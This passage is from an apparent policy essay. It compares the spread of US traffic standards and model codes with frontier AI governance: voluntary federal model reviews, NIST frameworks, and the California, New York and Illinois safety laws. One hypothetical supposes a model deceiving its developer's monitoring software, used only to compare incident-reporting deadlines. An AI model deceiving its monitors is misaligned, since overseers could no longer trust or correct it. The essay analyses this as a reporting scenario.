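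A manual helps its readers match one another's practices only if they expect it to last. The committee behind the MUTCD lost its federal sponsor in 1979 and carried on as an independent organization. CAISI, a government office, could not easily do the same. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

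### The voluntary reviews of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up voluntary government reviews of powerful AI models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads the technical side, and its director uses classified benchmarks to decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models".

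A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order prohibits using this part to create a mandatory license or permit.

People bargained over the length of the review, as one would expect when delay is costly. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14.

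Officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline and presented it to companies on August 4. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. Some of its content leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During a review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. The text was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

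A secret framework cannot do the job of a voluntary manual, because state legislatures cannot copy or cite it and companies that were not invited cannot prepare to meet it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that such companies might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

Commentators also dispute whether the reviews are voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but is subtitled "A Voluntary Framework with Mandatory Implications". Conner goes further and calls the system de facto licensing.

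"Licensing" is too strong a term for the order's legal effect, since the order creates no penalty for releasing a model without a review, but it is a more plausible description of the companies' incentives. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration had required Anthropic, one of the leading developers, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that fears the same treatment may consider a 30-day review a small burden by comparison. In that case, the threat of suspension would influence its decision much as a penalty would.

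### How a manual gains force without a mandate

Legislatures can reward people for following a manual without requiring them to. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids certain intentional uses of AI, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and fines reach $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot fix. One way for a company to escape liability is to both substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework and discover the violation through its own internal review.

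The Texas act refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile, so NIST, a federal agency, can change a Texas legal defense by editing the profile. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management framework.

Colorado included a similar protection in its 2024 law on AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. The law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company that found and corrected a violation had a defense if it otherwise complied with the NIST framework, a comparable international standard or an equivalent. Legislators moved the law's start from February to June 2026. Before June, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to challenge the law and the Justice Department intervened, according to the law firm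 Pillsbury (2026). Companies that had built their compliance programs around the defense could not be sure that it would survive.

Contracts can make a manual binding between two parties. If a hospital's purchase agreement requires a software supplier to follow the NIST framework, the hospital can sue for breach when the supplier does not. Pillsbury (2026), advising financial institutions on the agent initiative, said that early participants may help shape the standards before these influence procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions.

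A company that publicly claims to follow a standard also takes on some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false claim as deception. The FTC brought a series of such cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for transferring personal data from Europe.

Insurers have a reason to want companies to follow safety standards, because they pay when something goes wrong. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, which draws partly on the NIST framework. If such insurance became common, a company that ignored the manuals could pay more for it or fail to get it. The market is still young, so most developers face little of this pressure today.

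Courts can give a manual weight even where no legislature has acted. A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a published manual is convenient evidence of what careful people do. Traffic engineers told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that such lawsuits were one reason they stayed close to the MUTCD.

Following common practice is not a complete defense, however. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few other tugs had them, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer could likewise follow every recommendation in the NIST framework and still lose a lawsuit, especially since the framework lets the developer decide how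 much risk is acceptable.

### How many follow the manuals

The companies that have agreed to the testing of new models are at least known. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreements to give NIST access to major models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. These five companies include several of the best-known American developers. In June OpenAI also said that it would comply with the new executive order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

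These numbers are counts of promises. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not make test results public or cover every frontier company. It also warns that the new reviews could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review period is too short to find the risks. The AP reported that Trump asked the leading companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a further voluntary safety pact, and that by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

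The number of organizations that follow the NIST framework is harder to establish because NIST does not certify users or keep a register of them. Researchers can survey managers about whether their organization uses the framework, but a manager who says yes may have run the full set of tests or only borrowed the four headings for a policy document.

NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework, published in 2014, had the same problem. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of US organizations used it in 2015 and projected 50% by 2020. In 2020, GAO reported that most of the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure sectors had not developed methods to measure their sectors' adoption of it. There was still no reliable official count after six years, and the AI framework is less than four years old.

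Outsiders could check a stop sign by looking at it, but they can rarely check an AI company's internal tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations that companies run themselves or buy from assessors they have chosen. This overlooks the government's own testing, but since CAISI stopped publishing its results, the public has had little from the government to compare with the companies' claims.

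### Who writes the manuals

Developers help write the standards used to judge them. The June order told agencies to design the review framework "with AI developers", and Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, relayed a July report that the government was negotiating with them. Their influence on the result is unclear, because Semafor's sources said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the August meeting. The agent standards are "industry-led" by design. Companies that help write standards have a reason to favor tests their own models already pass, or requirements that smaller competitors would struggle to afford.

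The argument for involving developers is that they know things nobody else does, because they have built the models, seen them fail and run most of the existing tests, often on systems that no outsider has used. An agency with $10 million a year cannot reproduce that knowledge, and a manual written without it might call for tests that don't work. This is a good reason to consult developers, but a weaker reason to let them choose the passing score, which depends on how much danger other people should have to accept.

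By contrast, most of the organizations on the MUTCD's committee buy signs or rely on them, so they are technically competent without being the manufacturers. AI has no equally large group of expert buyers, although banks, hospitals and insurers may become one.

Another remedy is to separate the people who set a standard from the people who apply it. Under the June order the NSA's director does both, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the lack of any outside check that could catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers, such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centers do not depend on developers' money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They already have secure facilities and suitable staff,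 but an extra assessor would add time and cost. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, which are now secret or don't exist. Federal agencies would still make the final decision on which models are covered, using a benchmark the public cannot see.

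## Model codes: one draft law for many legislatures

Traffic engineers can learn from a manual how to build a stop sign, but police need a statute to fine drivers who ignore it. A model code is a draft of such a statute, which each legislature can amend before passing.

An *interstate compact* also begins as a shared text, but it is a contract between states. Under the Driver License Compact, for example, member states report a visiting driver's convictions to the driver's home state. A state that joins a compact cannot amend its terms alone, and some compacts need the consent of Congress. A legislature that passes a model code remains free to alter it, so a code is easier to accept than a compact.

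### The Uniform Vehicle Code

Herbert Hoover's National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, which produced the urban sign manual, also wrote a traffic law for the states to copy. Its committee borrowed many provisions from existing state laws and worked with the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers whom the states appoint to draft such texts. The conference approved the Uniform Vehicle Code in March 1926 after more than two years' work, according to its *Final Text of Uniform Vehicle Code* (1926). The code's four acts covered registering vehicles, preventing theft, licensing drivers and regulating traffic.

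States took up the code quickly. Pennsylvania enacted a vehicle code based on it in 1927, and Delaware followed in 1929. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Uniform Act Regulating Traffic on Highways* (1930) reported that about half the states had adopted the code, fully or substantially, or had used it to revise their laws. By about 1932 that number had risen to 34 of the 48 states, according to the conference's *Uniform Traffic Laws*. Some legislatures found the whole package too much. Utah's considered all four acts in 1927 but could not give them serious attention because of their length and complexity, according to the Utah Highway Patrol's *Uniform Act Regulating Traffic on Highway*.

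The figure of 34 overstates adoption, because it includes states that only revised their own laws "in harmony" with the code. One of the four acts covered driver licensing, but fewer than half the states tested new drivers at the time, so at least 11 of the 34 must have had no driving tests. Minnesota took only the "pertinent portions" of the traffic act.

The drafters expected some variation and tried to control where it occurred. They left blanks for the names of state offices and marked some clauses as optional. A state could extend the traffic rules to college driveways, for example, or let its highway commission supervise signs that cities put up. The act barred cities from passing conflicting traffic rules, so one vote by a state legislature could harmonize the rules of hundreds of towns. It also required the state highway commission to make its road markings conform, as far as possible,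 to the system in other states, which gave the sign manuals legal backing.

The conference opposed a federal traffic law. It thought the federal government should gather the best experience from around the country and leave the rules to the states. Its evidence that the code worked was mostly testimony from governors of states that had adopted most of it. Governor Pinchot of Pennsylvania credited one part with shrinking the market for stolen cars and lowering theft insurance rates, but he also said his state had required certificates of title before it passed the code.

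The conference dissolved shortly after 1948. According to NCUTCD, the National Committee on Uniform Traffic Laws and Ordinances took its place on the joint committee that wrote the sign manual. The National Committee also maintained the code, with support from the heads of state motor vehicle departments. AAMVA, their association, still recommends in its *Uniform Vehicle Code* that every jurisdiction adopt the code. But the National Committee published its last full edition of the code in 2000 and later went dormant. A federal agency has published three new editions of the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD) since then.

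### The Uniform Law Commission's record

The Uniform Law Commission dates from 1892, and every state has taken part since 1912. Its members are more than 300 unpaid lawyers, including judges, professors and some legislators. The Commonwealth of Virginia's *Report of the Commissioners for the Promotion of Uniformity of Legislation* (2026) describes how the Commission produces an act. A study committee considers whether states need a uniform law on a subject. If so, a drafting committee works on a text for at least two years, and the full Commission debates it at two annual meetings before the states vote on it, one vote each. The commissioners then try to get their own legislatures to pass the act. About 30% of the $5.2 million annual budget pays for this last stage and for public education.

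The results vary enormously, as a few of the Commission's acts show.

| Act | Approved | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Commercial Code | Early 1950s | Every state, in some form |
| Uniform Trade Secrets Act | 1979 | 52 jurisdictions |
| Uniform Transfers to Minors Act | 1983 | All 50 states |
| Uniform Athlete Agents Act | 2000 | 42 states |
| Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act | 2019 | Few states, if any |

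The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods, checks, secured loans and other everyday business, is the Commission's greatest success. The Commission decided in 1940 to attempt it, spent ten years drafting it with the American Law Institute, and needed another 14 to get it enacted across the country, though Louisiana never adopted the article on sales of goods. Uniformity mattered a lot to the people the code governs. A bank that handles checks from every state gains from a single set of rules and usually cares less about what each rule is, so this is close to the matching problem that sign manuals solve. An endowment helps pay for the code's upkeep.

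The Commission's act on self-driving cars looked like a similar opportunity, because cars cross state lines every day. It relies on an *automated driving provider*, a company that declares itself the legal driver of particular vehicles. Nobody can register a self-driving car until such a company has claimed it, and the company is responsible if the car speeds. The Commission approved the act in July 2019 and recommended it "for enactment in all the states" (Uniform Law Commission, *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act*, 2019, cover).

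Few states, if any, seem to have enacted the uniform act. By May 2021, 38 states and the District of Columbia had their own laws or executive orders, according to ATPRC's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2021), an analysis from a transportation policy center at the University of Alabama. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that still recommended that states pass the uniform act. Arizona, Louisiana, Montana, Nevada and the District of Columbia passed driverless vehicle laws in 2025, according to the States Newsroom's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules* (2025).

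One likely reason is timing, since a legislature that has just passed a law is reluctant to replace it with someone else's. The act also lacked firm backing from potential supporters. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a very positive step in *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act*, but cautioned states against adopting it until the Commission fixed two problems.

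If a car registered in a state with the uniform act drives itself into a state without it, its legal driver may change at the border. The company is the legal driver in the first state. In the second, the general definition of a driver applies, which may make the person in the front seat the driver even though they have not been controlling the car. States also define self-driving cars differently. ATPRC found that Nevada counted vehicles from Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, which still need a human ready to take over, while Colorado and Connecticut started at Level 4.

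Yet the states converged on some points without the act. FBT Gibbons' *AV Compliance Is Still a State-by-State Slog for Now*, a law firm's survey, lists 22 states that let self-driving vehicles operate and require them to be able to obey traffic laws. Twenty of those states also require that a vehicle be able to bring itself to a safe condition if its system fails. Legislatures probably got much of this language from one another and from the industry.

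### How uniform laws drift apart

A model code becomes less uniform as each legislature makes its own changes, often to satisfy a particular opponent. For example, a uniform act on consumer debt judgments has been before a Pennsylvania House committee since March 2025. Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026) predicts that it will need "non-uniform changes" to satisfy a Philadelphia legal aid group. Those changes may improve the law, and the bill would probably fail without them, but they will make Pennsylvania's version different from other states' versions.

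Small edits can quickly make a model code less uniform. If a code has ten clauses and each legislature has an independent 5% chance of changing any given clause, the chance that a state passes all ten unchanged is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance that two particular states both do is about 36%. Among 50 states, about 20 would change something, though each would leave nearly all of the text alone.

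Updates cause a second kind of drift. According to the Uniform Law Commission, 42 states enacted its 2000 act on agents who represent student athletes. The Commission revised the act in 2015 and counted 12 enactments of the new version in its 2017–18 annual report. If those 12 states were among the original 42, and no state had made changes of its own, then all 861 pairs of states had matching laws before the revision and only 501 (58%) did afterward. The revision may well have been better law, but it made state laws less uniform until the other states adopted it.

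A drafting body can avoid this by leaving a successful act alone, but then the act ages. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2025) announced an update to the trade secrets act, which had gone 40 years without one. Courts can reduce the differences a little. Both the 1930 traffic act and the 2019 vehicle act have clauses about interpreting the text with uniformity among the states in mind, so a judge in one state should consider how judges elsewhere have interpreted the same words. These clauses don't help where the states' wording differs.

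### Model laws on AI

The Uniform Law Commission has not drafted a law on frontier AI. In September 2023 it formed a committee to study state governments' use of AI, including purchasing, audits and appeals, according to the committee's charge as reproduced by CDIA, a trade association for credit bureaus and similar companies. The Commission's *Study Committees* still listed the group in 2026 as considering whether an act was needed. The seven committees it added in February 2026 covered subjects such as deed fraud, pets in divorce cases and cash payments, but not AI, and none of the four acts it approved that July concerned AI.

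Advocacy bodies are quicker because they do not need a consensus among all the states. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings conservative state legislators together with businesses, published a set of model AI bills in February 2026. The set includes a Right to Compute Act, a ban on tax rules that single out AI, two bills against sexual deepfakes, and a Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, listed under building government expertise and removing regulatory barriers (ALEC, 2026). Montana enacted its own Right to Compute Act in 2025. These bills mostly limit what states may do to AI companies, so they would produce a different kind of uniformity from a common safety standard.

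Officials in particular industries have their own networks. The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), which writes model insurance laws, had AI on the agenda of a July 2026 meeting that drew 76 legislators from 32 states. NCOIL (2026) called the meeting the best attended in its history. State insurance commissioners had already agreed on a model bulletin in December 2023 explaining what they expect of insurers that use AI, and about half the states had issued it by 2025. A commissioner can issue a bulletin without a vote in the legislature, which helps explain why states issued it so quickly.

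Lawmakers from many states have also cooperated informally, through a working group that discussed a common approach to AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado enacted a law of this type in 2024. A similar bill in Connecticut failed that year after the governor threatened a veto, and Virginia's governor vetoed another in 2025. A shared draft could get a bill introduced in several states, but supporters still had to persuade each governor.

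### How frontier safety laws spread

The laws on frontier AI spread without any model code. The first attempt was California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have imposed duties on companies that supply computing power as well as on developers, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it after strong opposition from the industry, and asked for the expert report that Bommasani and colleagues wrote. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a much lighter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the framework must include the precautions the company will take when a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability.

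New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. An earlier draft had also required outside evaluation of models, which the final text made optional. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, follows the same plan but requires an audit.

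The result is three similar laws in about ten months. The table compares them as of December 2026, drawing mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) and *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Illinois dates come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the New York law's revenue threshold and starting date come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

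| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, on a closely similar definition |
| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review yearly | Publish, follow and review yearly | Publish, follow and review yearly |
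| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Among the smaller differences, New York and Illinois require large developers to keep a current ownership filing with the state, and California does not. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, while CSIS found no such protection in the New York act.

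Bills in other states have the same structure. According to a CSIS comparison that goes up to June 2026, the Massachusetts bill would leave audits optional and the Michigan bill would require them. In Utah, a Republican legislator introduced a frontier bill in 2026 that added plans for protecting children. He withdrew it under pressure from the White House, and it is due to return in 2027.

CSIS concludes that the strictest proposals failed, while laws close to existing company practice passed. The largest developers published safety frameworks before any state required them, and Anthropic had offered legislators its own proposal. The states were therefore copying the industry as well as each other. That made agreement easier, but it also makes the shared text a poor guide to what a legislature would want if it started from the risks. Legislators most often dropped the provisions that went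 furthest beyond current practice, such as shutdown duties and mandatory outside evaluation.

### One incident, three deadlines

Suppose engineers at a large frontier developer discover at 9 a.m. on Monday, February 1, 2027, that one of its models has been deceiving the company's monitoring software in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. All three states count this as a critical safety incident. The company's deadlines depend on whether anyone is in immediate danger.

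| State | Nobody in immediate danger | Imminent risk of death or serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days (360 hours): Tuesday, February 16 | 24 hours: 9 a.m. on Tuesday, February 2 |
| New York | 72 hours: 9 a.m. on Thursday, February 4 | 72 hours: 9 a.m. on Thursday, February 4 |
| Illinois | 72 hours: 9 a.m. on Thursday, February 4 | 72 hours: 9 a.m. on Thursday, February 4 |

California's deadline is the longest of the three in the first case, by 12 days, and the shortest in the second, by two days. No state has the strictest rule in both. A careful company would plan around the earliest deadline each time, so it would have a first report ready within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in an emergency. Once it has written the report for New York, sending it to California on the same day takes almost no extra work. The company may therefore treat the shortest deadline as a national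 one, and California's officials could hear about incidents sooner because of other states' laws.

Reporting deadlines apply only once an event counts as an incident. Suppose instead that thieves copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and nobody has yet been hurt. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, with an exception for deception by the model. Because the three laws are uniform on this point, the company might not have to report the theft to any of the states, even though the thieves could now run the model without its safeguards.

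If Illinois closed the hole and the other states did not, the company's lawyers would have to apply two definitions to every security breach while the first deadline approached. A difference of a few words in a definition, or in the event that starts the clock, could cause more work than the difference between 72 hours and 15 days. If one state counted from the first suspicion and another from the end of the company's investigation, the same 72-hour limit could produce quite different deadlines.

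### Is copying enough?

One argument for relying on copying is that the laws are already similar. CSIS compared nine documents, including state bills, the European Union's code of practice and voluntary commitments by companies, and found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. Only a handful of companies are large enough to have the full duties, and they can afford lawyers to handle differences between the laws. Perfect uniformity may also be unnecessary. A briefing in the Montana Legislature's archive quotes the federal vehicle safety agency's view that state laws on self-driving cars should aim for "sufficient consistency" and need not be identical.

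The opposing view is that differences too small to interest a legislator can still be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues also gave compliance costs as their reason for harmonization. For example, ATPRC found that Florida protected a self-driving car's original manufacturer from liability for harm caused by other people's modifications, while Michigan made mechanics liable for modifying a self-driving car without the manufacturer's consent, unless they followed its specifications. A repair shop with branches in both states would have to train its staff twice. CSIS also warns that disagreements over definitions and scope have often blocked legislation altogether.

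Nobody seems to have measured what the differences between frontier AI laws cost, and nobody could have done so yet, because California's was the only one of the three in force during 2026. The best-known estimate of the cost of differing state laws concerns privacy. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors a single federal privacy law, projected in 2022 that 50 separate state laws would cost businesses outside each state about $100 billion a year in total. That projection assumed every state had its own law, and privacy laws reach far more companies than frontier AI laws do, so it is a poor guide to the cost of differences among three statutes that share most of their text.

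Suppose complying with a new state law means hiring five people at $300,000 each, or $1.5 million a year. That is 0.3% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest company subject to the full duties. Fifty unrelated laws would cost it $75 million, or 15% of revenue. But if each additional law is nine-tenths copied from the first and costs a tenth as much to comply with, the other 49 add about $7 million, and the total stays below 2%. The burden therefore depends more on how much the laws differ than on how many there are. These figures are invented, but the argument doesn't depend much on them.

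Critics of a patchwork of state laws often confuse the cost of a requirement with the added cost of requirements that differ between states. Illinois's annual audit will cost developers money, possibly a lot, but a single audit report would cost about the same if Congress or all 50 states required it. Differing laws would add to that cost if a second state required an audit that covered different questions or refused to accept Illinois's auditor. A company that objects to the audit itself is therefore making an argument about safety policy, and a uniform rule would help it only if that rule required no audit.

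For now the evidence favors the first view, at least for three laws and a few companies. But copying leaves nobody to maintain the shared text, and this weakness will matter more with time. SB 53 provides for regular recommendations on updating its definitions, and New York's act lets the state make detailed rules. Neither state has to consult the other, and Illinois can amend its law at any time. Congress may also override the state laws, and bills to do so are pending. If it doesn't, the three statutes could diverge as the uniform acts did, and they have no drafting committee to propose a common revision.

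The Uniform Law Commission could write a model AI safety law, but its bylaws require at least two years of drafting. A committee appointed in early 2027 would therefore finish at the July 2029 meeting at the earliest, and most legislatures would first vote on the act in 2030. By then Illinois should have had more than a year of audits, and the drafters could see whether the audits had found anything that the companies' own reports missed.

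## Conditional grants and their record on American roads

A legislature can ignore a model code without losing anything, but one that refuses the terms of a conditional grant loses money. Since the 1960s Congress has attached conditions to highway money to get states to pass particular traffic laws. All 50 states adopted two of those laws within about four years, but many states abandoned a third as soon as Congress removed the financial penalty.

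### Four kinds of condition

The mildest kind of conditional grant offers states extra money for meeting a condition. In 1998 Congress authorized $500 million over six years for states that made it an offense to drive with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08%, according to GAO's *Highway Safety* (2003). States that kept a higher limit did not receive this money, but they lost none of their existing funding.

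Withholding is harsher, because it takes away money that the state would otherwise receive by formula. A state without a minimum drinking age of 21, for example, now forfeits 8% of its two largest streams of federal highway money. What happens to the withheld money depends on the rule. The Federal Highway Administration's *Financing Federal-aid Highways* shows that money withheld over the drinking age lapses, while money withheld over roadside billboards goes to other states.

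A transfer penalty leaves the money with the state but restricts how the state can spend it. States without an adequate law against open alcohol containers in cars must move 2.5% of the same highway money into safety work.

Congress can also refuse a benefit to a state's residents. This is not strictly a grant condition, because the state government loses no money. The REAL ID Act of 2005 set minimum standards for driver's licenses. If a state does not meet them, its residents cannot use their licenses as identification to board domestic flights or enter certain federal buildings.

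### How a state loses the money

The 0.08 rule followed the usual sequence for withholding grants. Congress passed the statute in October 2000. *0.08 BAC Sanction* (2001), a summary from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists six criteria for a state's law, including that it cover all drivers, make driving at 0.08 an offense in itself, and let police enforce the limit without another violation first.

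The deadline was October 1, 2003, the first day of federal fiscal year 2004. A state that missed it would have 2% of certain highway construction funds withheld. The share rose by two percentage points a year, reaching 8% in fiscal year 2007.

A state that adopted the law late could still recover all its withheld money if the law was in force by October 1, 2007. After that date, each year's withheld money lapsed four years after the government first withheld it. A state with $600 million a year in affected funds would have had $12 million withheld in the first year, then $24 million, $36 million and $48 million. It could have recovered the full $120 million by having the law in force by the deadline.

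Federal officials check compliance mostly by reading documents. NHTSA's lawyers check each year whether state laws on open containers and repeat drunk drivers meet the federal criteria. For some other conditions, the state certifies its own compliance. The Iowa Legislature's *Estimated penalty amounts for non-compliance with certain U.S. Code and CFR provisions* (2024) explains that the governor or a designee certifies each year, before January 1, that Iowa enforces truck weight limits and meets the federal standards for commercial licenses.

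The same document lists 18 penalties and records Iowa as compliant wherever compliance depends on state law. The condition that states suspend the licenses of people convicted of drug offenses has almost no force, because a state also satisfies it if the governor and legislature formally declare that they oppose such a law.

### Motorcycle helmets

The Highway Safety Act of 1966 let the federal government withhold 10% of a state's highway construction money, and all of its highway safety money, if the state ignored federal safety standards. One of the 13 standards that followed in 1967 called on states to make every motorcyclist wear a helmet. No state had such a law in 1965, according to CDC's *MV PICCS Intervention*. Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, in a report for NHTSA, count 22 states with helmet laws by the end of 1967 and 14 more in 1968. By 1975 the total was 47.

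California, Illinois and Utah did not comply with the federal helmet standard, and the secretary of transportation began proceedings against them in 1975, eight years after the standard appeared. *A Case for Helmet Use*, by Livingston, recounts that Congress ended the power to penalize states over helmets before the secretary could use it. By 1979, 27 states had repealed their helmet laws or limited them to riders under 18.

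Observers in Colorado saw 99.7% of riders wearing helmets before the state repealed its helmet law and about 60% afterward. Motorcycle deaths across the country rose by 46%, from 3,312 in 1976 to 4,850 in 1979. Livingston, a senior NHTSA official who supported helmet laws, presents the two trends together, but repeal cannot explain the whole increase. The Congressional Research Service's *Motorcycle Safety* estimates that helmets reduce deaths by 37%. If so, a fall in use from 100% to 60% would raise a state's deaths by about 23%, and only about half the states had changed their laws. Much of the rest of the increase probably came from people riding more.

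Congress tried again in 1991, with a transfer penalty for states that did not have both a helmet law and a seat belt law. In 1995 it dropped the helmet requirement but kept the one for seat belts.

### The 55 mph speed limit

The national speed limit began as a way to save fuel. Arab oil producers cut off exports to the United States in October 1973, and on January 2, 1974, President Nixon signed a law that barred federal approval of highway projects in any state with a limit above 55 miles per hour. Every state complied within about two months. No other condition on highway money has worked so fast, probably because the threat covered all new projects and governors could blame the lower limit on the oil shortage.

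Road deaths fell from about 54,000 in 1973 to about 45,000 in 1974. People also drove less that year because gasoline was scarce and expensive. A National Research Council committee separated the effect of the speed limit from that of reduced driving and estimated in 1984 that the limit was saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year.

Congress had made the states adopt the limit but could not make them want to enforce it. Montana, which previously had no numerical daytime limit, fined speeding drivers $5 for wasting fuel. Congress responded by requiring states to show, using traffic measurements, that enough drivers were obeying the limit. The condition became much harder to check because officials now had to monitor drivers as well as statutes. In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates.

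The National Highway System Designation Act of November 1995 ended the national speed limit and the helmet penalty. Section 205 also barred the secretary of transportation from requiring states to spend federal or state money on metric road signs. The new Republican majorities in Congress wanted to return decisions to the states, yet the act also withheld highway money from states that did not set a blood alcohol limit of 0.02% for drivers under 21. Every state had set one by 1998.

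Most states raised their speed limits after 1995. Lee Friedman and two colleagues estimated in 2009 that the higher limits had increased road deaths by 3.2%, or about 12,500 deaths over ten years.

### The drinking age

Thirty states lowered their drinking age between 1970 and 1976, and some later raised it again after reports of more crashes among young drivers. Congress first tried persuasion, with a 1983 provision, still in the notes to the U.S. Code, that "strongly encourages" states to prohibit alcohol sales to people under 21. Over the following year, three states raised their drinking age to 21.

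On July 17, 1984, President Reagan signed a law under which states without a drinking age of 21 by October 1, 1986, would lose 5% of their main highway funds in the first year and 10% a year after that. *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?*, by the economists Miron and Tetelbaum, lists when each state's age of 21 took effect. Nineteen states already had a drinking age of 21 before July 1984, and 24 more reached 21 by the end of October 1986. Eight of those 24 did so in September or October 1986, around the deadline. The last seven followed over the next two years, ending with Wyoming in July 1988.

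Those seven states missed the deadline but lost little, because a state could at first recover withheld money by complying. That option ended on September 30, 1988, after which withheld money lapsed, but every state had complied by then.

Several legislatures made clear that they had raised the drinking age because of the federal act. Laws in Colorado, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, South Dakota, Texas and West Virginia would repeal the increase if the courts struck down the act. Laws in Texas and Kansas would restore the old age if the federal penalty expired. The Supreme Court upheld the act in 1987, so the clauses never took effect.

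### The 0.08 limit

Congress also tried a reward before a penalty with the 0.08 limit, so the limit offers the best available comparison of the two. In 1998 supporters proposed penalizing states that did not adopt it, but Congress created the $500 million incentive fund instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Drunk Driving* lists 15 states with the limit shortly before the fund was created. By the time Congress passed the penalty in October 2000, there were 18, according to the motorists' association AAA (2026). The reward had therefore brought in about three states in more than two years.

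States passed .08 laws much faster under the penalty. NHTSA's *08 BAC Illegal per se Level* (2004) reported that 45 states had one by March 2004, and the last five passed theirs later that year. At the earlier pace of one or two states a year, the 32 states that had no such law before the penalty would have taken at least 16 years.

The sums at stake were not large compared with a state's budget. A bill file from the Alaska Legislature put the expected loss at $3.58 million in the first year, rising to $14.3 million. The file still listed the money first among the reasons to pass the bill.

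### Open containers

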